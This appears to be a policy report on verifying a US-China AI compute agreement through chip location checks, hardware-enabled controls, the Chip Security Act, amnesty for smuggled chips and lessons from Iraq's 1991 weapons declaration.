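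Companies have already used parts of this technology. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, and many computers won't start if their firmware lacks a valid signature. But those products are meant to protect revenue and provide ordinary security, while an agreement would need protection against a government that owned the chips and could take them apart in a laboratory.

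### Building the controls into hardware

Ansari describes two designs for making such controls harder to remove. In the first, also by Petrie, the manufacturer would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would control a piece of circuitry that the chip needs and disable it when the allowance ran out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single enclosure would protect them all.

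Petrie and colleagues (2025) propose FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a design in which a "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would monitor the instructions and data going in and out, so it could count a training run's FLOP as well as check licences. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

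A single enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker who got through it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published figures on how much the extra processor would slow the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure and think strong physical protection could take several years.

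The two hardware designs are much less ready than software-based location checks. Ansari rates the location checks "near-term", meaning that they need engineering but no fundamental research, and both hardware designs "requires R&D", meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have them sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

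Chips sold in the meantime would lack the hardware, and so would chips already smuggled into China, though many of those may have worn out by then.

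## From US export enforcement to a system that rivals would accept

The US Congress may soon write some of these checks into law. The Chip Security Act would require proof that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not been diverted to China or another forbidden destination. The act is meant to enforce American export controls, so China would have no say in how it worked. But the records and software it produced could later help treaty inspectors.

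### What the Chip Security Act would require

Lawmakers have rewritten the bill several times. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) contains a version from June 2026, which negotiators may have changed since. That version covers AI chips and computers that are meant for data centres and already fall under the main US export controls. It exempts ordinary processors, network switches and all chips inside the United States.

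The Secretary of Commerce would choose how exporters must check on their chips. The bill lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from an American company, its subsidiary or another approved firm that all the chips under its control are accounted for
- location checks using a trusted landmark server
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country

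(The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but they are not the cryptographic kind.) Any one option could be enough, and the Secretary could set different rules for different regions and companies.

This choice would largely determine whether the law worked. Periodic audits alone might have missed the alleged Supermicro scheme, which involved replica servers, but a location check would probably have exposed it.

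| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which methods it plans to propose | 210 days after the bill becomes law |
| Commerce publishes draft rules | 270 days |
| Exported chips must have a checking method | 1 year |
| Commerce reviews possible improvements | 2 years, then yearly for three years |
| Commerce may require the improvements | up to 2 years after a review |

The first rules could use only methods that were already feasible when the bill became law, which rules out new hardware. The bill also states that it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch (a way to turn chips off remotely) or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they overburdened American companies, harmed national security and did not address foreign competition, but would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed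 analysis.

Two provisions are directly relevant to a future agreement. One allows the Secretary to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would amount to a registry of American chip exports. The other allows the Secretary to require companies to tell BIS when a check fails. The version that a House committee approved in March made these reports compulsory.

The government would spend little on this. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, costing a total of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. Grunewald and Aird expected a registry with random inspections to cost about that much every year. The ten employees would mostly write rules, process licences and prepare reports, so exporters, their customers or existing BIS staff would have to do the checking.

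### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. Senate leaders later agreed to attach a similar bill by Senator Tom Cotton to the annual defence bill, according to Roll Call. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes his endorsement as the last approval needed (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

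On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which runs to more than 4,000 pages. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that it includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- **The MATCH Act** would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that negotiators had softened it.

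As of 9 December the House had yet to vote, and none of the three bills was law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so their chances look good. But in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to remove a similar chip measure from that year's defence bill.

### The dispute over feasibility and deadlines

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, opposes the bill. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In a joint letter, the trade group CCIA and others asked lawmakers to evaluate the technology with the National Institute of Standards and Technology before requiring anything.

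Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia has been more positive in private. He told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" but had never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

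The two sides are partly talking about different things. Researchers have shown that location checks work on individual chips, and Nvidia has begun to require its own location software at some foreign cloud companies. Nobody has shown that such checks work across millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat them. The association's objection applies mainly to location checks, but the bill would also let Commerce choose audits, which companies and governments already carry out.

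The chip industry is also divided. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which six companies argue that better checks would speed up export approvals and increase sales.

Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or made at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but this reading of the text is sound. Predictable visits would undermine the random sampling that makes inspections efficient. Commerce could prevent this by requiring surprise visits in its rules.

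Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The original bill, from May 2025, would have required checks within 180 days instead of a year. Under the current timetable, better methods might not become mandatory until four years after the bill passes. At its late-2025 rate, Nvidia would ship almost 12 million H100-equivalents in the first year. Many would stay in the United States, but those exported before the rules took effect would be covered only if later re-exported or transferred. The deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could move faster.

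Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. This requirement resembles the expiring licences that some researchers propose, and it would give American authorities more control over chips abroad than the Chip Security Act would.

### China's objections

The Chinese government objected to chip tracking before Congress had required any. At the end of July 2025, it summoned Nvidia to discuss American work on location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). The United States had recently assured Nvidia that it could resume selling the H20 to China, so the complaint concerned a chip that Chinese companies could buy lawfully. Days later, an American official confirmed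 that the US government was discussing software or physical changes that would make chips easier to track.

Nvidia said publicly that its chips should have no back doors, kill switches or spyware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, argues that the bill forbids kill switches and that companies would keep location data to themselves unless they found a problem. But the June text says that the act doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, while leaving Commerce's other powers unchanged. It also lets the Secretary collect the location of every exported chip.

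In July 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and accused the United States of "politicising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu objected to the restrictions in general and did not mention tracking.

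China therefore has two separate complaints. An agreement might resolve the trade complaint by allowing more sales, but the security complaint would remain as long as the United States controlled the tracker.

American companies worry about distrust too. In September 2026 a group of trade associations told congressional leaders that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would harm its reputation abroad. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also warns that badly designed rules could damage the trust that American chipmakers depend on.

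### What joint control would change

A tracker run by the United States would give China little reason to trust an agreement. It would show the Americans where China's imported chips were without giving China any information about chips in the United States. China would also have to accept the Americans' word if they reported a violation. The United States would still have incomplete information, because the tracker would not cover chips designed by Huawei.

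| | Chip Security Act, June text | Agreement between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Exported data-centre chips under US controls | All AI chips in both countries |
| What a check must show | The chip is not in a forbidden country | The chip is in its declared building |
| Who chooses the method | The US Secretary of Commerce | Both governments |
| Who receives the results | Companies and, in some cases, BIS | Both governments or neutral inspectors |
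| Chips already smuggled | Outside the system in practice | Declared and monitored |

Joint control would have to cover each part of the location check. Inspectors from both countries would need to watch the manufacturer create the chips' secret keys and record the matching public keys. Otherwise the manufacturer could keep copies of the secret keys and use them to impersonate chips. Each country could place its own landmark server in the same sealed room and compare the times the servers measured. If only one country ran the server, it could add a delay to make a chip that hadn't moved look far away, or report a false time to hide a missing chip.

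Both governments would also need to receive the results at the same time. They would probably accept joint monitoring long before they accepted shared control over whether chips can run. If each licence needed signatures from both governments, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign.

Publishing the design would help reduce the fear of back doors. If the tracking software were public, Chinese engineers could read it, build their own copy and check that it matched the one on the chip. They could not check the chip's circuits this way, so they would also have to take some chips apart. If 1% of the chips delivered to China had been altered, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. At $25,000 each, these chips would cost about $7.5 million. But the engineers could still miss a small change among a chip's billions of transistors.

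Neutral inspectors could protect secrets by seeing every chip's location but telling the two governments only whether the declared chips were present. A full list of AI data centres would help an enemy choose targets in a war. But both governments would have to trust the inspectors not to leak the list, and much of the expertise in advanced chips is in the countries under inspection or their close partners.

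### Getting owners to declare smuggled chips

Even a jointly run tracker would begin with owners declaring their chips, and the owners of smuggled chips would have good reason not to. A declared serial number could lead American investigators back to the broker and the original sale. The United States could blacklist the owner, who might also lose the chips. US export rules also forbid anyone to use or service goods they know were illegally exported.

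A simple comparison shows what would persuade an owner who cared only about money. Declaring is worthwhile if:

cost of declaring < chance of being found × cost of being found

Suppose a company has 1,000 smuggled chips worth $25 million, and there is a 10% chance that inspectors will find them. If inspectors would seize the chips they find, hiding them has an expected cost of $2.5 million. If inspectors would also seize declared chips, declaring costs the full $25 million, and the company would need at least $22.5 million in compensation to make declaring worthwhile. But if the company could keep declared chips and only had to pay $1 million to move them to a monitored site, declaring would cost less than hiding.

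An amnesty that let owners keep their chips would cost much less than buying the chips back. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 466,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Buying them at $25,000 each would cost about $12 billion, or $24 billion at the black-market price in one of Epoch's cases, though used chips would be worth less. American politicians would also find it hard to defend paying people for chips the law had forbidden them to have.

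If smugglers expect an amnesty, they may bring in more chips before it starts. Negotiators could limit it to chips sold before the talks became public, since the manufacturer's records show when each chip was first sold. They could also protect owners but not the brokers who lied to sellers. Owners might still hesitate to identify their suppliers, so a neutral body could check the serial numbers without giving them to American prosecutors.

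An amnesty for private owners would leave inspectors with fewer missing chips to explain, provided the owners' government wants a complete list. It would not help if the Chinese government itself wanted a secret stock, because the government could seize private owners' chips or tell the owners to keep quiet.

### Iraq's first declaration

Iraq shows how much damage an incomplete first declaration can do. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq in April 1991 to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear-weapons material. Iraq's first declaration left out its uranium enrichment and biological weapons programmes. In June inspectors caught Iraqi trucks removing enrichment equipment, and in July the government admitted to enriching uranium. It did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995.

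Iraq had also secretly destroyed many undeclared weapons in the summer of 1991 without keeping proper records, so inspectors could not fully confirm its later claim that the weapons were gone. After the American-led invasion in 2003, US investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

China could face a similar problem with chips that burned out or were scrapped before an agreement. If it admitted after two years that it had missed 50,000 smuggled chips and said that half no longer worked, the United States might suspect it of hiding working chips. Negotiators could reduce this risk by allowing corrections without penalty for a fixed period and by asking owners to keep broken chips until inspectors had seen them.

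The comparison with Iraq fails in two important ways. Iraq had lost a war, and the Security Council imposed inspections and sanctions on it. Nobody could do that to the United States or China, so both would have to keep consenting to inspections. Iraq's government also owned the weapons it was hiding, whereas private companies hold many of China's smuggled chips, so the Chinese government could make an incomplete declaration without lying.

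### Do strict export controls help?

Strict controls could make an agreement easier to verify by keeping AI chips in fewer countries. By Epoch AI's figures, stopping all smuggling would have left China with about a third less compute at the end of 2025, and inspectors could have traced nearly all of the rest to a lawful import or a Chinese factory. Limits on chipmaking equipment would also slow production in China, which would be the hardest for inspectors to count. On this view, Congress should tighten the controls now and negotiate later.

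The argument works only if the controls are enforced. Under a ban, Chinese companies still want the best chips, and brokers can profit by supplying them. A ban also gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, whose sales are missing from American records. A licensed sale at least leaves a record of the buyer. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October 2026 would be nearly 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. Inspectors would have a much better starting point for tracing those chips than for tracing a similar number of smuggled ones.

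Tracking could also make looser controls safer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the United States could export more chips to trusted partners if it could tell where the chips went. The June text similarly asks Commerce to consider more flexible export rules for chips with good checks. For an agreement, tracked sales look more useful than a ban that smugglers can get around. But every additional chip in China would add to the compute the Chinese government could use if it later decided to cheat.

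### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI compute, declare their chips or admit each other's inspectors. They have made at least one narrower commitment. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections or mention chips.

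Around the time of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Congress argued about which chips China should be allowed to buy. Senate Democrats accused President Trump of negotiating away the export controls, and Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress should set export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks with China. The White House replied that it had the most rigorous export controls in modern history.

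Chip sales are one of the few things the United States could offer China in return for inspections. If the defence bill passes in December 2026 with the 18-month ban, the administration could not offer Blackwell chips until about mid-2028.
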